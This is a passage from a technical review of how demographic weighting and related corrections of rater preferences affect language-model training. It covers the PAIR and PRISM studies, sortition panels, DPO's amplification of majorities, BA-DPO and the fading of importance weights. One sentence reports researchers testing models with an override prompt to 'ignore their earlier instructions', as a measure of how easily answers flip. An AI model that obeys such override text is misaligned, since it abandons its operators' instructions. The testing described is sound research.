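They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 2,000 of the tweets, five times for each set. On 500 other tweets, they compared the probability the model gave to "offensive" with the share of real raters who had chosen that label, and used the average gap to measure calibration. The gap was larger with both skewed sets than with the representative set, and it grew with the shift. With the corrected set, it stayed close to the representative set's gap at every level of shift.

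Accuracy hardly differed when measured by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms in the model's yes-or-no answers. The simulated skew rarely changes those answers. Away from the limits of 0% and 100%, the skewed set lowers the share of "offensive" labels by a third of the shift, and the more skewed set lowers it by half. With a shift of 30 points, a tweet that should score 70% scores 60% or 55%, which is still a "yes". The error would rarely matter for a filter that removes everything above 50%, but it would matter for a moderation team that sends borderline tweets to human reviewers.

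For hate speech, copying did not clearly help. Only 16.7% of the labels were positive, and for shifts between 10 and 20 points, the representative set gave the worst calibration of the four. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label combined with their simulation design. For example, if no real rater considered a tweet hateful, the rate of hate speech labels among type A raters cannot fall below 0%, while a shift of 20 points raises the rate among type B raters to 20%. The representative set therefore averages 10% and the skewed set 6.7%, which is closer to the real rate of zero. This problem disappears among the 360 tweets that 40% to 60% of raters had labeled as hate speech. For those tweets, the corrected set performed about as well as the representative one, and apparently better than the skewed sets.

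PAIR is good evidence that a model trained with correct weights reflects them in its predictions. It doesn't test whether a developer could find the correct weights, because the raters differed only in which of the two types they were, and the researchers knew each rater's type, which a developer wouldn't know for real raters.

### PRISM and the lottery for a panel

PRISM is one of the few public preference datasets with enough information about real raters to weight their judgments. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. A participant's opening message received up to four responses from different models, and the participant rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave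 two responses per turn. Participants chose their own subjects, but the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial matters.

Each rating carries an anonymous identifier linked to the rater's age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, employment status and marital status. All participants came from Prolific and spoke English, and the sample as a whole was disproportionately white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues recruited about 300 people in the US and about 300 in the UK to match census figures on age, gender and ethnicity, but these two samples were still somewhat skewed.

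Sana and colleagues converted the ratings into 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters, or about 41 each. The conversion discards the strength of each preference, so scores of 61 and 60 produce the same comparison as scores of 90 and 20. Ghafouri and colleagues found PRISM participants whose ratings of identical content differed by 15 points or more, so some of the comparisons are probably close to random, regardless of their weight.

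Sana and colleagues used sortition, the selection of decision-makers by lottery, to make the data resemble US adults. Organizers of citizens' assemblies use it to pick a panel from a pool of volunteers, with quotas to keep the panel balanced. Here the pool was the PRISM raters, the panel had 145 members, and the quotas covered seven characteristics. The LEXIMIN algorithm looked at each rater's chance of selection and found a lottery over panels meeting the quotas that made the smallest chance as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

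They used the lottery in two training methods. The Hard Panel method drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. The Soft Panel method kept everybody's comparisons and used each rater's chance of selection as the weight w_i in the loss above. They compared both methods with a model trained on all the comparisons without weights (Full PRISM), one trained on PRISM's census-matched US sample (US-Rep), and the original model with no preference training (Base).

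They ran the experiment on pretrained versions of Meta's Llama that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The models had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Every training run had 3,538 updates, so models trained on less data went through each comparison more times.

### A constitution written by the public

To judge the models' answers by a standard that did not come from the PRISM raters, Sana and colleagues used a set of principles from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a project of Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. For that project, 1,002 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

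The participants matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. Race was not one of the matching criteria because the recruitment company's tools did not cover it. Huang and colleagues also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, after a trial without this filter produced poor data.

Software divided the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. A statement supported by 90% of each group would score 0.81, while one supported by 100% of one group and 60% of the other would score 0.60. They chose an effective cutoff of 0.723 so that the resulting constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution at the time.

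The 75 clauses therefore describe what the two groups had in common. That was sensible for writing a single chatbot's rules, but it makes the constitution a poor test of demographic weighting, which matters most where groups disagree. A model could move much closer to the balance of American opinion on a divisive subject without doing any better on these clauses.

### How the five models ranked

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all. Each of the five models answered every question, and GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers by how well they fit the clause. It did this five times per question, with the answers in a different random order each time. The score below is the average number of the other four answers that an 8-billion-parameter model's answer outranked.

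| Model | Raters | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Base | none | none | none | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the Soft Panel beat Full PRISM 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The Hard Panel beat Full PRISM 61.8% of the time and US-Rep 57.6% of the time. The ranking was the same for the smaller models. The Soft Panel's lead over Full PRISM grew with model size, from 0.038 points on the four-point scale at 1 billion parameters to 0.076 at 8 billion.

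Weighting therefore had a measurable but very small effect. The confidence intervals cover variation among questions and rankings, not how much the result would change if Sana and colleagues trained each model again from a different random starting order. The judge also slightly favored longer answers, which won 53.7% of all pairings. If the Soft Panel's answer was the longer one about three quarters of the time, that could produce a 52% win rate without any difference in values. Sana and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and rank overall, so length doesn't explain the whole table, but a two-point lead is small enough for length or training randomness to matter.

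### Why the weights rise with the chance of selection

A classical survey weight is 1 divided by a person's chance of selection, whereas the Soft Panel's weight is the chance of selection itself. The two rules don't conflict because they refer to different steps.

*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes how organizers select the panel for a citizens' assembly. They send letters to randomly chosen people, and typically 2% to 5% agree to take part. The organizers then draw the panel from this pool of volunteers. If person i joins the pool with probability q_i, the organizers should pick that person from the pool with a probability proportional to 1 ÷ q_i. The q_i and 1 ÷ q_i then cancel, so everybody in the population has nearly the same chance of being on the panel.

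In the earlier example, 1 in 500 young people with degrees joined the pool of 1,000 raters, compared with 1 in 5,000 older people without degrees. A panel of 100 that matched the census would need 25 of the 500 young graduates and 50 of the 100 older non-graduates, so their chances of selection from the pool would be 5% and 50%. The post-stratification weights for these two groups, 0.5 and 5, have the same ratio. People who were less likely to join the pool are more likely to be selected from it.

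But LEXIMIN doesn't estimate q_i. It keeps the chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow, so its weights resemble those from raking or calibration and have the same weakness with combinations of characteristics. The equal chances that Flanigan and colleagues describe also depend on inviting people at random, whereas PRISM's raters chose to join Prolific.

A rater's chance of selection cannot exceed 100%, which limits how large a weight can be. With 145 places for 1,394 raters, the average chance is about 10%, so no rater can have more than about ten times the average weight.

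### What could explain the panel's lead

Sana and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same objective on average. If L_i is rater i's average loss and π_i is that rater's chance of selection, then the average of the panel's loss over all the panels that the lottery might draw is

(1 ÷ 145) × Σ π_i L_i

Rater i is on the panel with probability π_i, and each panel member's loss has weight 1/145 in the panel's average, so rater i's expected weight is π_i/145. Because the selection probabilities sum to 145, the panel's expected loss equals the Soft Panel's loss.

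The Hard Panel was one random draw from a lottery whose average is the Soft Panel, and it contained a tenth of the comparisons. If only representativeness mattered, the Soft Panel should have done about as well or slightly better, because it has the same balance and less random error. But the Hard Panel's advantage over Full PRISM was about six times the Soft Panel's. Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN covers rare combinations of characteristics better than PRISM's own US sample does, and treats similar people alike. However, the Soft Panel also has these properties, because they come from the lottery.

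Repetition is a more likely cause. The Hard Panel's model was trained on each comparison about 20 times, US-Rep's about 12 times and the other two models twice, and the scores follow the same order. More repetition also changed the models more. Sana and colleagues checked for this by stopping training early for the Hard Panel and US-Rep models, when their parameters had changed about as much as those of the models trained on all the data. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank modestly. Even then, the Hard Panel's model had been trained on each comparison about 12 times. Since none of the models had previously been trained as assistants, frequent repetition may simply have made them better at answering questions in a way the judge liked.

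Training a model on judgments from 145 raters drawn at random, without quotas, would separate the two explanations. If it did as well as the model trained on the Hard Panel after the same number of updates, the quotas would not explain the Hard Panel's performance. None of the five models was trained this way. Drawing several Hard Panels would also help, because a single panel may include unusually careful raters by chance.

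The Hard Panel also came mostly from outside the US. Of its 145 members, 56 were in PRISM's US study, 27 were in the UK study and the rest were from elsewhere. Sana and colleagues allowed this because too few US raters were available to fill the quotas comfortably. For example, a devout Black widow from Kenya could count towards the quotas for religious, widowed and Black Americans. Yet this panel beat US-Rep, whose 230 raters all came from the US sample, on a constitution that Americans had written. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nationality, because US-Rep also matched fewer characteristics, but it gives little support to the idea that the score measures closeness to the American public.

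The Soft Panel's two-point lead may have a cause unrelated to demographics. Sana and colleagues describe dividing by each rater's number of comparisons for both panel methods, but list Full PRISM as unweighted training on all pairs. They remark elsewhere that their objectives preserve "equal voter voice", so it is unclear whether the baseline also used this division. If Full PRISM was ordinary DPO, raters who made more comparisons had more influence, and the Soft Panel corrected this as well as the demographics. The effect may be small because PRISM asked every rater for six conversations, but the lead is also small. Training with the division and equal weights for all raters would show how much each correction contributed.

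### A second dataset

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the version of the study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds tests with other weighting functions and panel sizes, and with a second preference dataset. It concludes that the correction is useful but "dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still performed best on PRISM, while the Soft Panel was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding much better data.

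This fits the suspicion that the Hard Panel's success depends partly on which comparisons it happens to keep. It also changes the practical advice. The first version recommended enforcing representativeness when collecting preferences instead of correcting the data afterward, but both of its methods corrected data that Kirk and colleagues had already collected. A developer with good data from many raters has no strong reason to discard nine tenths of it, and can use the weighted loss with little extra effort.

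### Raters recruited through networks

Demographic weighting assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics were about equally easy to recruit. This assumption fails if raters come through friends, employers or online communities, because well-connected people receive more invitations. Suppose people with 20 contacts on a platform are ten times as likely to be invited as people with two. If those with 20 contacts prefer casual responses and those with two prefer formal ones, weighting by age will not correct the imbalance. A simple correction would give each person with 20 contacts a tenth of the weight of a person with two.

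*Graph-Preference Learning*, another paper at the same conference, uses relationships among raters to weight each person's feedback toward a chosen target population. In experiments with simulated networks and language-model preference data, the method recovered the target population's preferences more accurately than standard training and reduced performance gaps between language groups. It requires a record of who is connected to whom, which most preference datasets lack and which raters may consider more private than their age.

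### Proportional outcomes without group labels

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group raters by their favorite response instead of asking who they are. They want the model to give each response about as often as people favor it. Under standard training, by contrast, even a bare majority can determine nearly every answer.

Comparisons set an upper limit on the share of raters who have a given response as their favorite. If only 20% of raters prefer response C to response B, C can be the favorite of at most 20%, because anyone whose favorite was C would have chosen it over B. Kim and colleagues compare each response with every other response and use the lowest percentage as its limit. They then set the model's probabilities in proportion to these limits.

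Suppose 50% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, B, A. A wins half of its comparisons against either rival, so its ceiling is 50%. B also has a ceiling of 50%, from its comparison with A, and C has a ceiling of 20%, from its comparison with B. Dividing each ceiling by their sum, 120%, gives about 42% for A, 42% for B and 17% for C. Every group's favorite gets at least five sixths of the group's share of raters, but B gets 42% instead of 30%.

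Kim and colleagues prove that no method can recover the shares exactly from comparisons of two responses. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie, and A is the favorite of half the raters. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but then A is nobody's favorite.

They compared their proportional method with standard RLHF on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. People preferred standard RLHF's recommendations to a randomly chosen movie 78% of the time, but it never recommended some people's favorites. People preferred the proportional method's recommendations only 60% of the time, but it recommended each movie at a rate equal to at least 49% of the share of people whose favorite it was. The trade-off is unavoidable because a rule that always picks the response that beats every other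 one can't also pick minorities' favorites some of the time.

The results were weaker with a language model. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about favorite colors, using 1,000 simulated people. The trained model's answers beat the original model's 62% of the time with the proportional method, compared with 86% with DPO, and the worst-served group still got only 9% of its share. In a test of writing styles, where GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences, the worst-served group got 50% of its share with the proportional method, compared with 38% with DPO, and the two methods' win rates were almost the same.

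The method gives groups influence in proportion to their share of the raters, not their share of an outside population. If 80% of the raters are under 40, people under 40 have 80% of the influence. A developer who knows the raters' characteristics could combine the two approaches by calculating the percentages from weighted comparisons. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) also needs no group labels. It learns a set of reward functions so that the share of functions favoring a response matches the share of raters who favor it. Each function leads to a separate model, which suits a product that can offer several.

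Proportional methods and weights can only favor responses that raters saw. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study with representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries, found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models. When all the candidate responses reflect similar values, raters with different values cannot express them through their choices, so a developer needs more varied responses before better weights can help.

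### Biases that raters share

Weighting changes the balance between groups, so it cannot correct an error that every group makes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could produce such errors. If a whole workforce judges responses under the same time pressure, for example, raters of every age may favor whichever answer looks finished. The paper treats this as a plausible hypothesis that developers should test, and notes that correlated errors among raters would also reduce the effective sample size.

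Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, correct for shared biases inside the loss. The developer names an attribute that should not count, such as length, and the method gives each rater k a number θ_k for how strongly they favor it. The loss for a comparison becomes

ℓ = −log σ(u + b), with b = θ_k × (d⁺ − d⁻)

where d⁺ is 1 if the chosen response has the attribute and 0 if not, and d⁻ is the same for the rejected response. If both responses have the attribute, or neither does, b is 0 and the loss is ordinary DPO.

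The size of each adjustment to the model is proportional to σ(−u − b). Suppose θ_k is 1, so that this rater would choose the longer of two equally good responses 73% of the time. At the start of training, when u is 0, this factor is 0.27 for a vote for the longer response and 0.73 for a vote for the shorter one. Without the correction, it would be 0.5 for both. BA-DPO therefore also reweights votes, but it gives extra weight to votes against the rater's habit instead of to people from under-represented groups.

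To test the method against a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues added a first name suggesting a gender and a race to the end of each response in an existing dataset. On average, sixty simulated raters favored some names over others. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of names suggesting women to 96% in a model that had used women's and men's names about equally. With BA-DPO, the probability was 54% to 55% for a model with half a billion parameters and 49% for one with 8 billion. Across gender and race in both models, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

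They also trained on judgments from 227 real raters, who tended to prefer long answers. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens and the larger model's by 68. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Some of the remaining increase may be worthwhile, since longer answers are sometimes better.

The experiments included Group-DRO, which gives more weight to the groups whose judgments a model fits worst. It removed only 4% to 18% of the planted biases and none of the extra length. Unlike survey weighting, Group-DRO doesn't match groups to their population shares, but its failure illustrates the same limit, because reweighting groups can't remove a preference they all share.

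BA-DPO corrects only the attributes that the developer names. When Ferrara and colleagues named one of two planted biases, the other stayed in the model. More fundamentally, votes show how raters' biases differ but not how much bias the raters share. If all raters prefer long answers, the votes look the same whether longer answers are better or the raters share a bias toward length. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as frequent as it was before preference training, which also preserves any bias the model already had. The developer can set a different target but has to justify it on grounds other than the votes, as with the choice of a target population.

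The two corrections are compatible because a survey weight multiplies the loss, while BA-DPO adds a term inside it. A developer could use survey weights to balance age groups and BA-DPO to discount a preference for longer responses that all the groups share. With either correction, a developer who wants to estimate individual raters' biases needs a record of which rater made each judgment. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating those estimates as personal data.

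## Whether the trained model reproduces the weighted proportions

A weighted survey estimates a proportion, such as 51.5% of the public preferring response A to response B. A model trained on the same weighted judgments may produce A 65% of the time, or almost always, because common training methods exaggerate majorities. Weights can also lose their effect if training continues long enough. Even with good weights, a developer has to test whether the finished model reproduces the weighted proportions.

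### How DPO exaggerates a majority

Suppose that many raters compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and that a weighted share q of them prefers A. The weighted DPO loss for this pair is

−q log σ(u) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(u))

where u is β multiplied by the change in the log-odds of A over B since DPO began. The slope of this loss is σ(u) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(u) = q. If the starting model finds the two responses equally likely, u is simply β × log(π(A) ÷ π(B)), which gives

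log(π(A) ÷ π(B)) = log(q ÷ (1 − q)) ÷ β

DPO recovers the proportion, since σ(u) is its estimate of how raters would vote, but the model produces A at a different rate. The model's odds of producing A are the odds of a vote for A raised to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power when β is 0.1.

In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, 61% of the unweighted pool preferred A. The odds are 0.61 ÷ 0.39, or 1.56, and the tenth power of that is about 88, so the model produces A 98.9% of the time. Weighting lowered the preference for A to 51.5%, which gives odds of 1.06. The tenth power of that is 1.82, so the model produces A about 65% of the time.

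| Weighted share preferring A | A's rate with β = 0.1 | A's rate with β = 0.5 | A's rate with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 40% | 48% | 49% |
| 51.5% | 65% | 53% | 51.5% |
| 53.5% | 80% | 57% | 53.5% |
| 61% | 98.9% | 71% | 61% |
| 65% | 99.8% | 78% | 65% |
| 75% | almost 100% | 90% | 75% |

Weighting therefore matters most near an even split. With β at 0.1, each percentage point of preference around 50% changes A's rate by about 10 points. Weights that lower the preference for A from 55% to 45% reduce its rate from 88% to 12%. Lowering the preference from 75% to 65% is an equally large correction to the survey estimate, but A's rate stays above 99%, so users of the model would be unlikely to notice.

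DPO magnifies sampling error in the same way. The raked estimate of 51.5% had a confidence interval of about ±4.6 points. At the low end of that interval, the model would produce A 22% of the time, and at the high end, 92% of the time.

A developer could set β to 1 to make the rates match the preferences, but the model would then reproduce raters' mistakes too. If 95% of raters preferred a correct answer and 5% chose a wrong one by mistake, the model would give the wrong answer 5% of the time. Exaggerating the majority is useful when one response really is better, but harmful when the developer wants to preserve the percentages, as Coyne recommends for judgments about what a community believes.

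### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that the model can adjust its odds for this prompt without affecting others, that it samples responses from its own probabilities, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Real training usually stops before that point, which makes the result less extreme. RLHF has the same optimum if the reward model fits the votes exactly and β sets the penalty for differing from the starting model.

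The starting odds also matter. If the model initially produces A only 10% of the time, a 51.5% preference for A raises that rate to just 17%. The preference would have to be about 55.5% for the model to produce the two responses equally often.

The assumption that many raters judge the same pair is often false. Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so most of its comparisons were each judged by only one person. For such a pair, q is either 0 or 1, and DPO keeps raising the odds of the preferred response over the other as long as training continues. The model can then learn about disagreement only by generalizing across similar prompts, which the formula does not describe.

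### Training on two groups' opinions

Liu and colleagues tested how closely models follow the proportions in their training data. They selected OpinionQA questions on which the most common answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They trained models on half the questions, with 25 rewordings of each, and tested them on the other half. In a 70% mix, for example, 70% of the training examples favored the Democrats' answer and 30% favored the Republicans'.

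The experiment used three pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. All five training paths began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Four then added DPO (with β = 0.1), group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, here eight, and training makes the answers that score above average more likely. The stages before the last normally used an even mix of opinions.

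The researchers took each model's most probable answer to every question and counted how often it matched each group's. Amplification is the number of percentage points by which the resulting split was more lopsided than the training data. Averaged over the eight uneven mixes from 10% to 90%, the highest possible score is 25 points. These are the averages across the three models and three pairs of groups:

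| Training path | Amplification on questions covered in training | Range | Amplification on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 | −8.8 |

On the covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and training path amplified the larger group's share. The exception was Qwen on the education questions after SFT, GRPO and DPO. The result also held with different random seeds and when the researchers mixed general training data with the opinions.

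Part of this amplification arises because the researchers scored each model by its most probable answer. A model that gave the Democrats' answer a probability of 60% on every question would match a 60% mix perfectly but score 100%. This matters most for SFT, whose loss is lowest when the probability of an answer equals its share of the examples. When Liu and colleagues compared complete answer distributions instead, amplification remained but was smaller for every path, and it fell most for SFT.

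The comparison of distributions also has a weakness. The training examples contained only each group's most common answer, although the groups often disagreed only slightly. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an answer, a model that exactly copies a 60% Democratic mix gives that answer a probability of 60%. This is more extreme than either group, so the model gets the maximum score for agreeing with Democrats even though it has reproduced the mix correctly.

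The models' confidence is better evidence that DPO exaggerates. Liu and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty). When the training data were evenly split, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone but about 0.7 after SFT and DPO. For a question with two options, 0.7 means that the model gives one of them a probability of about 95%. One possible reason is that 25 rewordings cannot split evenly. If 14 favored one answer and 11 the other, DPO's optimum under the formula would be 92% for the more common answer.

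GRPO favored the majority's answer less strongly than its objective would suggest. The experiment had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the best strategy was always to give the majority's answer. But if all eight answers to a question choose the same option, their scores hardly differ and the model has little to learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why GRPO amplified the majority least when it followed DPO, which had already made the models confident.

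### New questions and reasoning

On questions not covered in training, the models still moved toward the larger group, but less than the data did. Most of the movement came as a group's share of the examples rose from 30% to 70%, with little change beyond that. The effect was weakest for education, where the average split was 9 to 22 points less lopsided than the data, depending on the model and path.

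This result is probably the more relevant one for most chatbot conversations, because preference data cover only a small part of what people ask. A developer who weights raters could therefore overshoot the target on subjects that appear often in the comparisons and fall short elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the models to write out their reasoning before answering, using example reasoning that GPT-5.4 had written to support each answer. Reasoning reduced the amplification enough that, after DPO, the answers were slightly less lopsided than the data.

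However, the reasoning models were almost certain of each answer after reasoning. A reasoning model trained on a 70% mix might side with Democrats on 70% of the questions, yet give the same answer to any one question nearly every time. The researchers had each model write only its most probable chain of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether repeated attempts would lead to different answers in the right proportions.

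### Correcting a model that already leans one way

A developer may start with a model that already favors one group. To test whether new data could correct this, Liu and colleagues used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama, ranging from one that sided with Democrats on none of the party questions to one that did so on 99% of them. They then trained each version again on every mix of opinions.

A second round of SFT brought every version to an even split with a mix between 40% and 60%. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of examples from the other side.

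The DPO formula predicts this difference. When q is 50%, log(q ÷ (1 − q)) is zero, so the lowest loss is at the starting odds. The data would have to favor an answer by about 61% to 39% to bring a model from producing it 1% of the time to 50%. The optimum for SFT depends only on the data.

Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the hardest to correct. When GRPO came last, no mix produced an even split in four of the 11 versions of Llama, five versions of Qwen and eight of OLMo. When DPO came last, the same was true of three versions of Llama, seven of Qwen and none of OLMo. Correct population weights in DPO can therefore still leave the model unrepresentative, because DPO changes the starting model's preferences instead of replacing them. A developer could increase the weights to compensate, but the weights would then no longer describe the population and would have to change with every new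 starting model.

Models that gave similarly balanced answers also differed in how easily a prompt could change those answers, which a test of average opinions would not reveal. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore their earlier instructions and give the other group's answer. Among Llama versions with two stages of training, those that were balanced throughout switched 58% of the relevant answers, while those that sided with Republicans at first and became balanced later switched only 7%.

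The preferences also spread to other models. In another experiment, the researchers had partisan versions of Llama answer questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models' opinions moved toward those of their teacher's political, educational or religious group, although the training data contained no opinion questions. Developers often train one model on another's output, so they should test the new model's opinions even if they weighted the human judgments used to train the first.

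### Why weights can fade during training

In a weighted average, a weight of 4 always counts four times as much as a weight of 1, but the effect of example weights on a neural network can fade during training. A large network can often fit every training example, and once it does, it no longer has to fit some examples at the expense of others, which is the tradeoff the weights would influence.

For a pair with a single judge, the loss is −w log σ(u), where w is the weight. The loss keeps falling as u grows, whatever w is, so the weight affects only how fast u grows. Suppose an older rater with a weight of 4.02 judged one pair, a young graduate with a weight of 0.30 judged another, and training could adjust u separately for each. With a step size of 0.1, σ(u) would reach 97% for the older rater and 75% for the graduate after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, it would be above 99.6% for both.

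Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in real networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

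Mislabeling 5% of the photographs didn't preserve the effect of the weights, because the network memorized the wrong labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't help either. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of it, but how much depended on the size of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton offered no principled way to choose that size.

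Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect, unlike lowering their weight. The panel that Sana and colleagues drew by lottery is a selection of this kind, so its influence should not fade as the effect of weighting does. Copying examples does not prevent this fading if the network can fit them all.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, for certain models, weighting the examples does not change the final model. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training without weights. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every training step adds some combination of the examples' inputs to the parameters. If none of the inputs is a combination of the others, only one total change of this kind fits all the examples exactly. Weighted and unweighted training therefore produce the same model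 if they start from the same point and both fit the data perfectly. Zhai and colleagues show that very wide neural networks behave in almost the same way, even if the example weights change during training.

They also prove that regularization makes little difference unless it clearly worsens the fit to the training data. In a small demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, weighted and unweighted models ended up the same under a mild penalty. They diverged under a penalty 100 times as strong, which also prevented them from fitting the images. The proofs explain why the effect of weighting fades, but they can't predict when this will happen in a particular language model because they require training to continue indefinitely and cover only linear and extremely wide networks.

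### Disagreement and early stopping

Weights keep their effect if the model can't satisfy every judgment. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove for linear models that weights still determine the solution on the part of the data that the model cannot separate. If one rater chooses A and another chooses B for the same pair, no model can fit both votes, and the best compromise depends on their weights. This is the situation in the DPO formula and in PAIR, the experiment by Eckman and colleagues that copied labels, because every tweet in PAIR had several labels that often conflicted.

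Stopping early is the other protection. To explain why it works, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on 100 images each of two common digits and 10 each of two rare ones (*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*). Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare digits by step 150, but only began to tell the rare digits apart around step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four by step 70.

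The same order appeared in a simplified model that could be solved exactly. Without weighting, the model learned to distinguish two common classes √R times as fast as two rare ones, where each common class has R times as many examples as each rare one. For R = 10, that is about 3.2 times as fast. Weighting each class by 1 divided by the square root of its frequency made the speeds equal, but the final model was the same with or without weighting.

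A survey weight uses the full ratio instead of its square root. In the simplified model, full weights would make the distinction between the rare classes the faster one to learn, by the same factor of 3.2. If a developer stops training early, the model's balance may therefore depend on the stopping point as well as on the population figures. Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied categories with correct labels, so the exact factor may not apply to groups of raters with different tastes.

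Sometimes developers retrain only a network's last layer, which leaves too few adjustable parameters to fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights remain effective in this case but need to be larger than usual. For a simple type of data with two classes, they calculate the weight that gives both classes the same error rate:

weight on the rare class = r + (r − 1) × δ ÷ (2s − δ)

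Here s is the rare class's share of the data, r is the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ is the number of adjustable parameters divided by the number of examples. If 20% of the examples are in the rare class, r is 4. With five examples per parameter, δ is 0.2 and the weight should be 7 instead of 4. With unlimited examples, it would be 4. If δ is at least 2s, no weight can make the error rates equal. Equal error rates are a different goal from matching a population, but the result is another reason not to assume that a weight of 4 has four times the effect.

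### Which kinds of training are at risk

The weights are most at risk of losing their effect when a large model trains on a small dataset many times, with one judgment per pair and little regularization. Typical preference training is much shorter. Liu and colleagues used three epochs, and Sana and colleagues trained their weighted model on each PRISM comparison about twice. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognize paraphrases, the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their effect, whereas developers usually trained BERT for three or four epochs.

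The weights probably still had an effect in those short runs, although none of the papers on fading tested DPO or reward models. A developer can check for fading by saving copies of the model during training and comparing each with an unweighted model at the same stage. If the two become more alike as training continues, the effect of the weights is fading. Collecting several judgments of each pair would help prevent this and let the developer measure disagreement directly.

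### Checking distributions and combinations

Testers should sample many responses to each prompt, because a tester who asks each question once can't tell a model that gives an answer 51% of the time from one that always gives it. They should use the settings that users will have and compare the proportions of answers with the weighted estimate for the target population. The questions should include some that the preference data didn't cover, since Liu and colleagues found opposite errors on covered and uncovered questions.

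A model can reproduce the proportion of people who hold each opinion and still misrepresent how many hold both of two opinions. If half of the public supports each of two policies but only 10% supports both, a model that answers each question independently, with a 50% chance of expressing support, will match both individual proportions but express support for both policies 25% of the time.

Williams and colleagues devised a test for this problem. For each of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, they calculated the average answer to every question. They then calculated how strongly the averages for each pair of questions rose and fell together across the groups. Finally, they compared the pattern in the models with that in the World Values Survey. A score of 1 means the two patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

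| Source of the answers | Match on pairs of questions | Match on pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on each group's Reddit posts | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Model told to answer as a group member | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Human answers in random order | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

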